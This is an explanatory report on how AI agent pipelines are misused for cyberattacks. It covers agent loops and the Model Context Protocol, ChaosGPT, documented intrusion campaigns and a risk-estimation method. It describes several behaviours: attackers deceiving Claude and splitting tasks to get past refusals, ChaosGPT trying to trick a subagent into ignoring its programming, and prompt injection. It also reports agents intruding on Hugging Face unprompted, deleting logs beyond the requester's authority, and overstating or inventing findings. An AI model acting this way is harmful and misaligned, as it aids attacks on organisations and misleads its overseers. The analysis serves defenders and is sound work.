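# Automated agent pipelines and the misuse of AI: how chaining raises the risk and which safeguards limit it

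## What an agent pipeline is and how a harmful goal enters it

An agent pipeline is a program that chains together a language model's outputs, and the actions the model triggers through tools, to pursue a goal that somebody has set. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and on its own it can only take in text and produce text. Companies attach search engines, code interpreters and databases to such models and let the resulting program write software, answer customers or research a question with little supervision. The same program will also work towards a harmful goal, whether its user set that goal or an outsider inserted it into the material the program reads.

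Misusing an agent pipeline differs from misusing a chatbot because the pipeline has tools. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes a person who works with a model without tools as becoming its hands, because the model lists the steps and the person opens the calendar, runs the command and sends the email. Doing this by hand is a nuisance for an honest user, but it also hinders someone with a harmful aim, since every step takes time and some require skill. A pipeline takes over part of that work.

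### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, takes actions through tools and reads the results. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes agents in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. A person states a goal in ordinary language. The program passes it to the model, along with a list of the tools that the model may ask for.
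2. The model writes a plan, or at least a next step.
3. The model produces a tool call, a piece of text that asks for a search, a command or some other outside action. The surrounding program reads that text and carries out the action.
4. The program adds the result, say a page of search hits or an error message, to the text that the model reads.
5. The model picks a next step in the light of the result, and the program goes back to step 3. The run ends when the model reports that it has finished, or when it hits a limit that the builder set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

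At step 3, the model only outputs a request. The program has to carry it out, so whoever runs the program can still refuse. Step 4 is more of a problem because it brings outside text into the loop. The model receives this text in the same stream as its instructions, so an attacker's web page can end up next to the goal the user typed.

Engineers call the code, memory and tools around a model its scaffolding. The model provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The platform operator, which can be the same company, runs the pipeline and decides which tools and permissions it has.

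In some pipelines, the programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. Anthropic calls these workflows and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. In the simplest workflow, prompt chaining, each call to the model works on the output of the last one, and the programmer can put a check, or gate, between any two calls. Someone defending a fixed chain therefore knows in advance where the checks should go. An agent's steps aren't known until it runs, so its defender has to attach checks to the parts common to every run, which in practice are the model itself, the tool calls, the messages and the logs.

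### Orchestrators and subagents

An agent can also hand work to other agents. The orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a goal into tasks. A subagent receives one of those tasks and returns a result, and passing a task or result between them is called a handoff. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a working example. A lead agent plans how to answer a user's question and saves the plan to memory, because a long run can exceed the amount of text that the model can hold at once. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and each one searches the web, evaluates what it finds and reports back. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to create more subagents. Finally, a separate agent adds the citations.

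Splitting a job among several agents can improve results substantially. Anthropic's multi-agent system identified the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the work, while a single agent searching step by step failed. On the company's internal research test, the multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, on legitimate research tasks. Multi-agent runs also used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as a chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. An attacker who rents a model must also pay for these extra tokens, and the traffic passes through the provider's computers.

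The contents of a handoff matter more for misuse. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task. When instructions were vaguer, subagents misread the task or repeated one another's searches. These requirements don't include the purpose of the overall work, so a subagent can compile a good list of password-testing programs without being told the goal it serves. Dividing work this way is sensible engineering, but it also means a harmful goal can move through a pipeline in pieces that don't individually reveal it.

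### The Model Context Protocol

Until recently, developers had to maintain a separate connector for each service they linked to a model, such as a calendar, a database or a search engine. In 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented a single open standard to replace those connectors. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the application that contains the model, a client is a connector inside the host, and a server is an outside service that offers data or tools. A tool is a function that the model can execute.

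MCP is now the usual plumbing. When the project behind the Model Context Protocol (2026) released a new version on 28 July, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the growth at fourfold since the start of the year. (Downloads are a loose measure of use, but the direction is clear enough.)

Two changes in the new version affect safeguards. First, every tool call sent over the web now carries the tool's name in a header, the part of a message that network equipment reads first, so a gateway between agent and tool can allow or block the call without opening the rest. The query stays in the body. In the project's example, the header names a tool called "search", and only the body shows that the search is for otters. A gateway that reads only headers can therefore control which tools an agent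 uses, but it cannot distinguish a search for otters from a search for malware. Second, the new version drops the session identifier that linked successive calls. This makes servers easier to run at scale, but operators have to keep their own record of which calls belong to one run.

### ChaosGPT

The first widely seen case of a pipeline with a harmful goal came in April 2023. Days earlier, the developer Toran Bruce Richards had released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's models in an agent loop. The description in *Auto-GPT*, published by Richards's company Significant Gravitas, said the program would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that an anonymous user named an Auto-GPT agent ChaosGPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality.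 The user also switched on "continuous mode", in which Auto-GPT stopped asking for approval before each step. The program's documentation warned that this mode was potentially dangerous.

According to Futurism's account of a 25-minute video the user posted, ChaosGPT could browse the web, read and write files, run code and communicate with other agents. Its plan began with finding the most destructive weapons available. It searched Google, found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. Later it delegated the weapons research to a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive the second agent into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching by itself. Vice reported that ChaosGPT's total effect on the world was two tweets from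 an account with 19 followers.

The ChaosGPT episode had most of the features of later and more serious cases, although *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows that it was perhaps a joke. The agent searched, delegated, and carried on after a refusal. Continuous mode runs until the goal is met or someone stops it, so one subagent's refusal blocked one route but left the goal, the loop and the search tool in place. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT, like the subagent, ran on GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's paid interface. If so, the same kind of model pursued the goal as orchestrator and refused part of it as subagent, which makes a refusal at one point in a pipeline poor evidence of how the other points will behave.

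ChaosGPT showed no ability to do harm in this episode. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, it lacked "both the intelligence and the means" to operate dangerous weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that it could not make workable long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. A few weeks earlier, a more careful trial had found similar limits in early versions of GPT-4. For OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the Alignment Research Center, an outside testing group, put these versions in a simple loop that let the model run code and delegate to copies of itself. The testers found it ineffective at replicating on its own, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, though they did not have the final model and could not do further training for the task.

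That reassurance no longer holds. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models working on a benchmark test got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone directing them to. Continuous running, which once carried a warning, is now a selling point, and Significant Gravitas' *AutoGPT* is now a platform for deploying "continuous AI agents". The Center for AI Safety drew the lesson that has held up best, which is that once somebody builds an AI capable of severe harm, only one person needs to ask for that harm.

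### An agent told to search for hacking tools

Most goals that should worry an operator are ambiguous, so an agent told to search for hacking tools is a more useful example than one told to "destroy humanity."

Many organisations keep a red team, a group of staff or contractors who attack the organisation's own systems to find the weak points first. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, describes a red team that gives a model broad permissions and lets it work out how several minor flaws could combine into a serious break-in. It also warns that attackers use models in their own operations to scout targets and develop attack tools. Red teams and attackers would give an agent similar instructions to look for much the same software. Such tools are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both legitimate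 and harmful work.

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), a study of how agents handle dangerous tasks, uses different criteria to decide whether different acts are harmful. A search for ways to build malware or get past security systems counts as harmful because of the searcher's intent, even if nothing follows from it. Running a vulnerability scanner, a program that probes computers for known flaws, counts as harmful when the target's owner has not given explicit permission. Intent is a workable criterion for researchers, who write the test cases and so know what the imagined user wants, but an operator doesn't know what a real user wants. Permission is easier to check because it leaves a contract or a list of approved systems, but it applies to a particular target, and an agent that is only searching for tools may not have one yet. Since neither the wording nor the search is enough to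 show whether the act is harmful, the operator has to look at who is asking, whose system is involved, and what the agent does next.

### Three arrangements

A harmful goal can enter an agent pipeline by three routes. The route determines who is making the request, whose system the pipeline runs on, and which parts of it the defender controls.

An attacker may build the pipeline, as happened with ChaosGPT and the 2025 espionage campaign described in the next section. The attacker then writes the goal, picks the tools, reads every message and can delete every log. The model may be the only part that someone else controls. ChaosGPT's user ran Auto-GPT but used OpenAI's model, so OpenAI could in principle have refused the requests or closed the account. If the attacker instead runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use without the developer's involvement, the developer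 can do neither.

A malicious user may also work on someone else's platform. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives a hypothetical example. A company gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install security updates. An insider asks it to apply an update to every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs even though the insider is not in the IT group with authority over them. The insider controlled only the wording of the request, so only the company could have prevented the deletion, by narrowing the agent's access or tying it to the permissions of the person asking.

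In the remaining arrangement, everyone who set up or uses the pipeline is honest, and the harmful goal enters inside a result at step 4 of the loop. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The agencies' example is a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware. Web pages and replies from connected tools can also carry such instructions. The attacker uses the agent's permissions, a pattern that security engineers call the confused deputy. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool attached to a purchasing agent and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

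The table sets out who controls each point. The attacker's own pipeline takes up two rows, because the choice of model changes the answer.

| Arrangement | Model | Tools | Messages between agents | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own pipeline, rented model | Model provider | Attacker | Attacker; the provider sees what its model reads and writes | Attacker; the provider has its own record of requests |
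| Attacker's own pipeline, open-weight model | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
| Malicious user on someone else's platform | Model provider, or the operator if it runs its own model | Platform operator | Platform operator | Platform operator, and the provider for model requests |
| Honest pipeline, hijacked | Model provider, or the operator if it runs its own model | Platform operator, and the owners of any outside tools | Platform operator, though the attacker's text may travel in them | Platform operator, and the provider for model requests |

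A safeguard works only at a point a defender controls. Even a good list of permitted tools for a company's own agents won't stop an attacker who runs a separate pipeline. A provider that watches for suspicious accounts may learn little from a hijacked pipeline, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer.

The provider and the operator have different evidence for judging the search for hacking tools. When an attacker runs the pipeline, the provider sees an account and a stream of requests, possibly from several subagents, and has to guess their purpose. On a company platform, the operator can find out whether the user belongs to the red team. In a hijacked pipeline, the best clue is a mismatch between the user's request and the agent's actions. For example, the user asked for a summary of the week's invoices, but the agent has started looking for ways into a server. The operator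 can spot this only if it keeps the original request alongside the tool calls, in a log that the agent has no permission to edit or delete.

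## What real attacks run through agent pipelines have shown

Between September 2025 and November 2026, investigators described intrusions in which attackers used agent pipelines against real organisations. Nearly all of these attackers built the pipeline themselves. The earliest accounts came from Anthropic, which ran Claude, the model those attackers used, and has an obvious interest in how people judge it. Security firms, journalists and a government ministry have since reported other cases. In most cases the agents achieved much less than their builders designed them to do, so an estimate of the risk has to start from what the agents achieved.

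### GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the activity, it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and brought in the authorities.

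In its public summary, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". It told CyberScoop, a security news site, that its reasons included overlaps with earlier Chinese state hackers and a list of targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The group also worked office hours, took weekends off and apparently stopped work for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic withheld some of its evidence.

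The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and a set of MCP servers. An orchestrator split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and handed them to Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the subagents did not see the wider plan. Anthropic describes the orchestrator once as Claude itself and once as the attackers' own program, which kept track of the attack, moved it from phase to phase and collected the results. If Claude split up the attacks, the plan must have passed through Anthropic's computers in some form, but if the attackers' program did, perhaps no single request ever contained the plan.

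Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of task, the attackers had to deceive it as well as split up the work. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Real red teams truthfully make the same claim every day, and Claude had no contract or list of approved systems to check it against. The deception lasted long enough for the campaign to begin. According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack", meaning a pattern across many requests, exposed the deception.

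A campaign went roughly as follows:

1. A person entered a target, and the agents surveyed its systems, often working on several targets at once.
2. The agents looked for a weakness, prepared a way to use it and tested that it would work. A person read their findings and approved the break-in.
3. Once inside, the agents collected passwords and keys and worked out what each one opened. A person authorised their use on the more sensitive systems.
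4. The agents searched databases and sorted what they found by its value as intelligence. A person decided what to take.

The agents also recorded their progress as they went, so the attackers could resume after an interruption. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams.

In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human spent two to ten minutes. In another, copying a database took Claude two to six hours and the human five to twenty minutes. The human share in both examples was between about 1% and 14% of the total time. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the campaign, which it inferred from the pace and volume of requests. At its peak the pipeline carried out several operations per second, far too fast for a person typing instructions. However,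 a fast pace does not yield a precise percentage. "Tactical work" has no natural unit, and Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, so it could not count the hours that the attackers spent building the framework.

The attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools for penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that red teams carry out. They put their own programming effort into connecting those tools to Claude. An agent told to search for hacking tools would find much the same network scanners and password crackers.

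Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group's pipeline could carry an attack from first survey to stolen data with a few minutes of supervision at a time. The group used it against thirty targets and stole data from a few, including a technology company whose databases the agents searched and sorted.

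### GTG-2002 and the extortion cases that followed

A few months earlier, Anthropic had uncovered an extortion campaign, GTG-2002. It called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", the practice of describing a program to a model and accepting whatever it writes. The attacker entered victims' networks through compromised VPNs, the encrypted connections that staff use to reach an office network from outside, and used Claude once there. According to Anthropic, people stayed "very much in the loop" in that campaign, whereas the spies behind GTG-1002 stepped in much less often, even though their operation was larger. They had automated the choice of the next step and kept only the approvals for themselves.

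A year later, extortionists were leaving that choice to agents too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases from the preceding eight months or so, describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They gave an agent a broad goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open, and let it study its surroundings, write its own scripts and keep going until it finished. They often did not understand the victim's systems themselves. In one break-in, they used a single stolen developer token, a digital key, to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic still calls this vibe hacking, but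 the term now covers much more delegation than it did in 2025.

### GTG-20006 and GTG-10007

Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that the GTG-1002 method "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". Those actors include state services, criminals and a lone political activist who worked for a month using stolen access to AI models. The method has spread partly because attackers can now download scaffolding that GTG-1002 had to write. But the claim covers only actors Anthropic investigated, and Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases over typical ones. The report is therefore good evidence that several kinds of attacker have adopted the method, though it provides little evidence of how many attackers have done so.

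GTG-20006 is a Russian-speaking group whose targets and methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. Groups like this have traditionally written their own malware and used it until security companies learned to recognise it, then had to start again, which took time and money. GTG-20006 tried to automate this work. It used what was in effect an ordinary agent loop, in which agents checked whether security products detected the group's tools, then altered, rebuilt and retested any flagged tool until no product flagged it. Other workflows set up phishing campaigns and watched for victims who fell for them. The human members mostly adjusted the saved instructions that drove these workflows.

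The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also took a complete software development kit for a military drone's vision system, and it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. It is less clear how many organisations the group successfully attacked. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a campaign that "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that appear only in the group's planning or scouting.

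The rebuilding loop's contribution is also unclear. Anthropic writes that capable attackers can now get around detections faster than defenders develop them, "at least in theory", but it does not report how often a rebuilt tool got past a security product or how long a rebuild took. The group got in mainly through phishing that abused the normal sign-in process for cloud email, and better-disguised malware does little to help with that. The rebuilding loop was the most novel part of the pipeline, but it may have mattered less to the thefts than the phishing did.

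GTG-10007 came closer to the standard arrangement of an orchestrator and subagents. Its members were Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha, and Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a Chinese university. They routinely ran what Anthropic calls agent swarms, in which a lead agent split the scouting of a target, or the work after a break-in, among many subagents running at once. The pipeline saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from each session for use in later ones.

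Part of the operation ran unattended. Thirteen agents downloaded material on a schedule from public websites, including American military and government ones. A second pipeline summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report and delivered it to a portal. A single download would have looked like research. An observer could have recognised the agents' purpose only from their standing list of subjects and the form of the finished product. This makes the fleet the closest real counterpart to the agent that searches for hacking tools.

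GTG-10007 had roughly fifty targets and a few confirmed successes. It took personal data on students from an education technology company, reached a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A separate workflow examined network equipment for unknown flaws and in a month produced more than a dozen that Anthropic calls "possible". The group did confirm several unknown flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory. Anthropic writes that the group directed its hands-on efforts exclusively at victims inside China, which fits the theft from the Southeast Asian agency only if the automated workflows carried it out.

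### BOSSAI

The provider of a model sees the requests but often not their results. Acronis, a security company, had a better view of an operation called BOSSAI because its researchers found the attacker's server, which held records of the operation's failures as well as its successes. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the server contained more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the attacker's command history and the stolen data.

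Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single attacker in Taiwan who built a "mesh" of 12 agents with separate but partly overlapping roles. Some maintained the infrastructure, while others scanned for weaknesses or attacked. The attacker told the agents not to bother him and aimed them at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities and emergency services. Lagonsin (2026), in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, adds that only nine of the agents were active in the period that Acronis examined, and that the agents never communicated directly. The attacker handled the handoffs himself, copying one agent's report and pasting it into the next.

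The agents collected data or gained access at about 10 organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. Emergency services in Taiwan suffered the most serious harm. The agents copied dispatch records for seven Taipei districts, with the times and street-level locations of incidents, and found a fire department platform that let anyone view patients' heart readings and ambulance video without logging in. Acronis writes in its summary that the attacker took medical data, but The Hacker News points out that Acronis, in its detailed account of the Taipei platform, reports only that the records were exposed.

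The agents attacked five other sets of targets connected with Taiwan's emergency services. They broke into the database of a company that supplies fire-dispatch technology, where the default password still worked. The other four attempts produced no confirmed break-in, and in one of them a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist. In Thailand, the attacker picked out 489 possible targets at 45 institutions, but the agents extracted data from only three universities. Lagonsin reports confirmed weaknesses at two more, but no confirmed theft.

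Many of the attacker's problems came from the models. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but mostly refused to attack, so he used weaker models with their safety training removed, which he ran on his own equipment. These missed targets and misread failed tests as successes. More than half of the serious findings from one testing tool were false. Acronis also reports that one agent found a Honduran military target but dropped it as out of scope, which its owner presumably would not have wanted. The agents also produced more text than one person could read. Hundreds of leads are of limited use to a lone attacker who has to sort the real ones from the invented ones, as GTG-1002 had to do with Claude's false reports.

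### CyberStrikeAI

In October 2026, someone used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool, against organisations in Japan. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, analysed the server behind the attacks, and The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings. The tool divided an attack among 44 agents, which together covered everything from the first survey of a target to the removal of data and the final report. It could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.

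The platform tested at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format with an index of evidence. The Hacker News mentions no confirmed theft from any of them. The consistent format is good evidence that the automation ran, since a person making notes would probably not have been so regular, but a report of a weakness does not show that a break-in occurred.

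TrendAI examined two other servers at the same time. On one, a person had led the attack and used a language model to plan it and write tools. Over 24 days, that attacker is confirmed to have stolen land and commercial records, Windows passwords and email. On the other, an experienced attacker had used AI only to help write scripts, for at least six campaigns since January. The most automated of the three operations therefore has the least documented success. Three cases are weak evidence, and the CyberStrikeAI activity had lasted only a short time, but they do count against treating the number of agents as a measure of danger.

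Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) takes its title from another automated tool used against Japanese and South Korean targets. It stresses that the role of AI varies from case to case, and adds that attackers still get in through outdated systems and faulty settings that organisations leave exposed to the internet.

### Evidence from a victim and from other companies

In July 2026, attackers used AI agents against government systems in Taiwan, and the government's confirmation of the incident is the best evidence that agents can carry out a serious intrusion. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by the security company Tenable, reports that in about four days the agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli firm that disclosed the attack, called it nearly fully autonomous. Taiwan's Ministry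 of Digital Affairs confirmed the incident but, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, described it as a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. The ministry's more modest description deserves more weight than Dream's because the ministry investigated from inside the affected systems and had nothing to sell.

Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* reports that Google has seen a similar shift among China-linked hackers, who are moving from asking AI simple questions to using agents that automate large parts of an intrusion, and who can now complete some campaigns in under six hours. Trend Micro has separately described two agent-driven campaigns in Latin America, apparently by unrelated groups, one Spanish-speaking and the other Portuguese-speaking. In July 2026, Microsoft researchers published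 an account, under the name CaptiveCrunch, of the hotel Wi-Fi scheme that GTG-20006 used to reach travelling officials. Anthropic cites that account for the method of theft and malware delivery. The account supports the existence of the scheme but not the claims about automation, for which Anthropic is the only source.

By November 2026, a Japanese-led investigation had counted about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). This figure does not measure how many victims the attacks reached.

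### The dispute over the 2025 report

Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 met considerable scepticism when it appeared. The most substantive complaint came from Toby Murray, a security researcher at the University of Melbourne, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025). He observed that the report had no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic could use the report to look for the campaign or test the company's account of it.

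That criticism still applies to GTG-1002. Anthropic's 2026 report provides indicators for several groups, including GTG-20006, and Acronis published its own for BOSSAI. These indicators make the later cases easier to check, but they concern different attackers and cannot confirm what happened in September 2025, so the 80 to 90% figure remains one company's estimate.

Murray also found the campaign unsurprising. Many steps in an intrusion resemble programming, so a programming agent should be able to manage them. Later cases support this view on technique. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine said that even the agents in the Taiwanese government attack relied on known weaknesses, such as poor passwords and exposed services. But Anthropic had conceded in 2025 that the tools were ordinary, and had said that the novelty was in how the work was organised and how little of it people did. Later evidence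 favours Anthropic on that point, since attackers in several countries, some of whom don't use Claude for their attacks, now organise their work in much the same way.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that experts questioned how autonomous the operation really was, and the later cases partly support their doubts. BOSSAI needed a person to carry every message, and the Taiwanese ministry saw conventional hacking alongside the agents. At least one case is stronger evidence of autonomy. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes a hacker who released agents against more than 1,200 websites from 25 September 2026 and, by her account, had nothing further to do. The agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The models cost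 about $5,000 to run, or about $50 per breach.

The same campaign is relevant to Murray's remaining doubt, about reliability. He suggested that GTG-1002 might have succeeded against so few of its targets because Claude gave false reports. The table compares the published results. The success rates are only rough because investigators count targets differently, and some include organisations that the attackers only scanned or listed.

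| Campaign | Targets | Confirmed results | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 organisations | A handful of intrusions | Chose targets, approved each escalation |
| GTG-20006 | More than 20 organisations, some only in planning | Email from at least eight organisations, among other thefts | Adjusted the workflows |
| GTG-10007 | About 50 organisations | Data or access at three named kinds of victim | Carried out some intrusions by hand |
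| BOSSAI | Hundreds of organisations | Data or access at about 10 | Carried every handoff |
| CyberStrikeAI | At least 19 organisations | Tests and reports, no theft reported | Not known |
| Autumn 2026 website campaign | More than 1,200 websites | About 100 companies breached | Launched the agents and paid for the models |

The website campaign succeeded against roughly 8% of its targets, and BOSSAI against no more than about 5%. By that measure agents remain unreliable attackers, which fits Murray's doubt. But he also warned that defenders would be foolish to assume that AI-enabled hacking would stay weak, and the website campaign did serious damage, breaching 100 companies despite failing 1,100 times. A low success rate protected organisations when each attempt took up a skilled person's time, but it protects them much less when an attacker can automate the attempts.

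Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have a stake in that debate, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that governments may need to restrict open models. The accusation is a fair reason to want evidence from other sources. Security firms also have an interest, since they sell protection against the attacks they describe, but Acronis and TrendAI drew on evidence from the attackers' own servers, and the Taiwanese ministry was reporting something that embarrassed it. LeCun may be right about why Anthropic publishes such reports, but the evidence for the attacks that others found does not depend on Anthropic's honesty.

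## Estimating how much a pipeline adds to the risk

A pipeline adds risk only to the extent that someone can do more harm with it than without it. A useful baseline is a single jailbroken reply. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbroken chatbot produces text, such as a list of tools or a piece of code, and the user must do everything else.

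### A procedure for the comparison

An assessor can compare the two in seven steps:

1. Fix the goal, the model and the person. If the model changes along with the scaffolding, nobody can tell which of them made the difference.
2. List the steps between the reply and the harm. Note how long each would take this person by hand, and whether they could do it at all.
3. Mark the steps that the pipeline's tools can carry out. Estimate how often each succeeds and whether the pipeline can tell when one has failed.
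4. Estimate how many attempts the person can afford, counting repeated requests, targets and sessions.
5. Estimate how many requests those attempts generate, and how likely it is that somebody notices and stops them.
6. Judge separately how bad one success would be.
7. Repeat the estimate on the assumption that refusals, errors and missed detections come in clusters, and report both results.

Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts made before anyone intervenes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from one success. The pipeline adds the expected harm from using it minus the expected harm from a single reply.

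For the same request to search for hacking tools, the result of step 3 depends on what the agent can do. If it has only a search engine, step 3 marks almost nothing, because the agent returns a list of software much as a chatbot would, and the person still has to install the software, aim it and interpret the output. If the agent can also run commands and reach a network, step 3 marks nearly everything.

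The calculations below show how much a result changes when an assumption changes. They use illustrative round numbers, not measurements from a real pipeline.

### Action instead of advice

The best evidence on this change comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which gave people capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. Participants had chatbots running the leading models of August 2025, and up to eight hours for the harder challenges. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, following plain instructions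 with no real security knowledge. A person stepped in only when a process hung.

This comparison breaks the rule in step 1, since the agent ran on newer models (Sonnet and Opus 4.6) than the chatbots did. Some of the gain probably came from the newer models. But the participants' difficulty in 2025 came partly from having to turn advice into working attacks, and an agent removes that difficulty if its model is good enough to act on its own advice. The challenges also had no defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would perform against a monitored network.

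### Refusals, retries and split tasks

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent. A person using a chatbot may give up after one refusal, but a pipeline can resend the request. The chance that the model refuses ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a pipeline that tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

Real models usually make the same decision each time they receive the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, the decision changed for only 18 to 28% of the prompts, and some of those changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer.

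Suppose a model always refuses 80% of harmful requests and refuses the other 20% half the time, so that its average refusal rate is 90%. If each request is tried ten times, the model will refuse about 80% of them every time, because retrying only helps with the borderline requests. If every request instead had a 90% chance of refusal on each independent try, that figure would be about 35%.

Larsen resent identical prompts to models far weaker than today's best. A pipeline that rewords its request between tries would probably get results between 35% and 80%. Current agents also show signs of clustering. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can keep a foothold in a system they have entered, allowed three attempts at each of 203 tasks. Safety policies blocked all three attempts on 22 tasks in one commercial scaffold and on six in another.

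Splitting a goal into tasks also changes the odds of refusal, because the model no longer sees the overall purpose. If a model refuses the whole goal 90% of the time but refuses each of ten innocent-looking parts only 5% of the time, and the refusals are independent, it accepts all ten parts at the first try with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, compared with 10% for the whole goal. But splitting also gives the model ten chances to refuse instead of one. Without retries, it therefore helps the attacker only if the model refuses each part less than about 21% of the time. If the refusals cluster, so that the model tends to accept or refuse all the parts together, splitting helps at higher refusal rates as well. The measured refusal rates in the next section show whether current models fall above or below this threshold.

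### Failed steps and saved progress

Unlike a single reply, which has to be right only once, a pipeline has to get through a series of steps. If an attack needs twenty steps and each works 95% of the time, the chance that all twenty work is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the pipeline checks each step and retries it once after a failure, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. All twenty steps then succeed 95% of the time.

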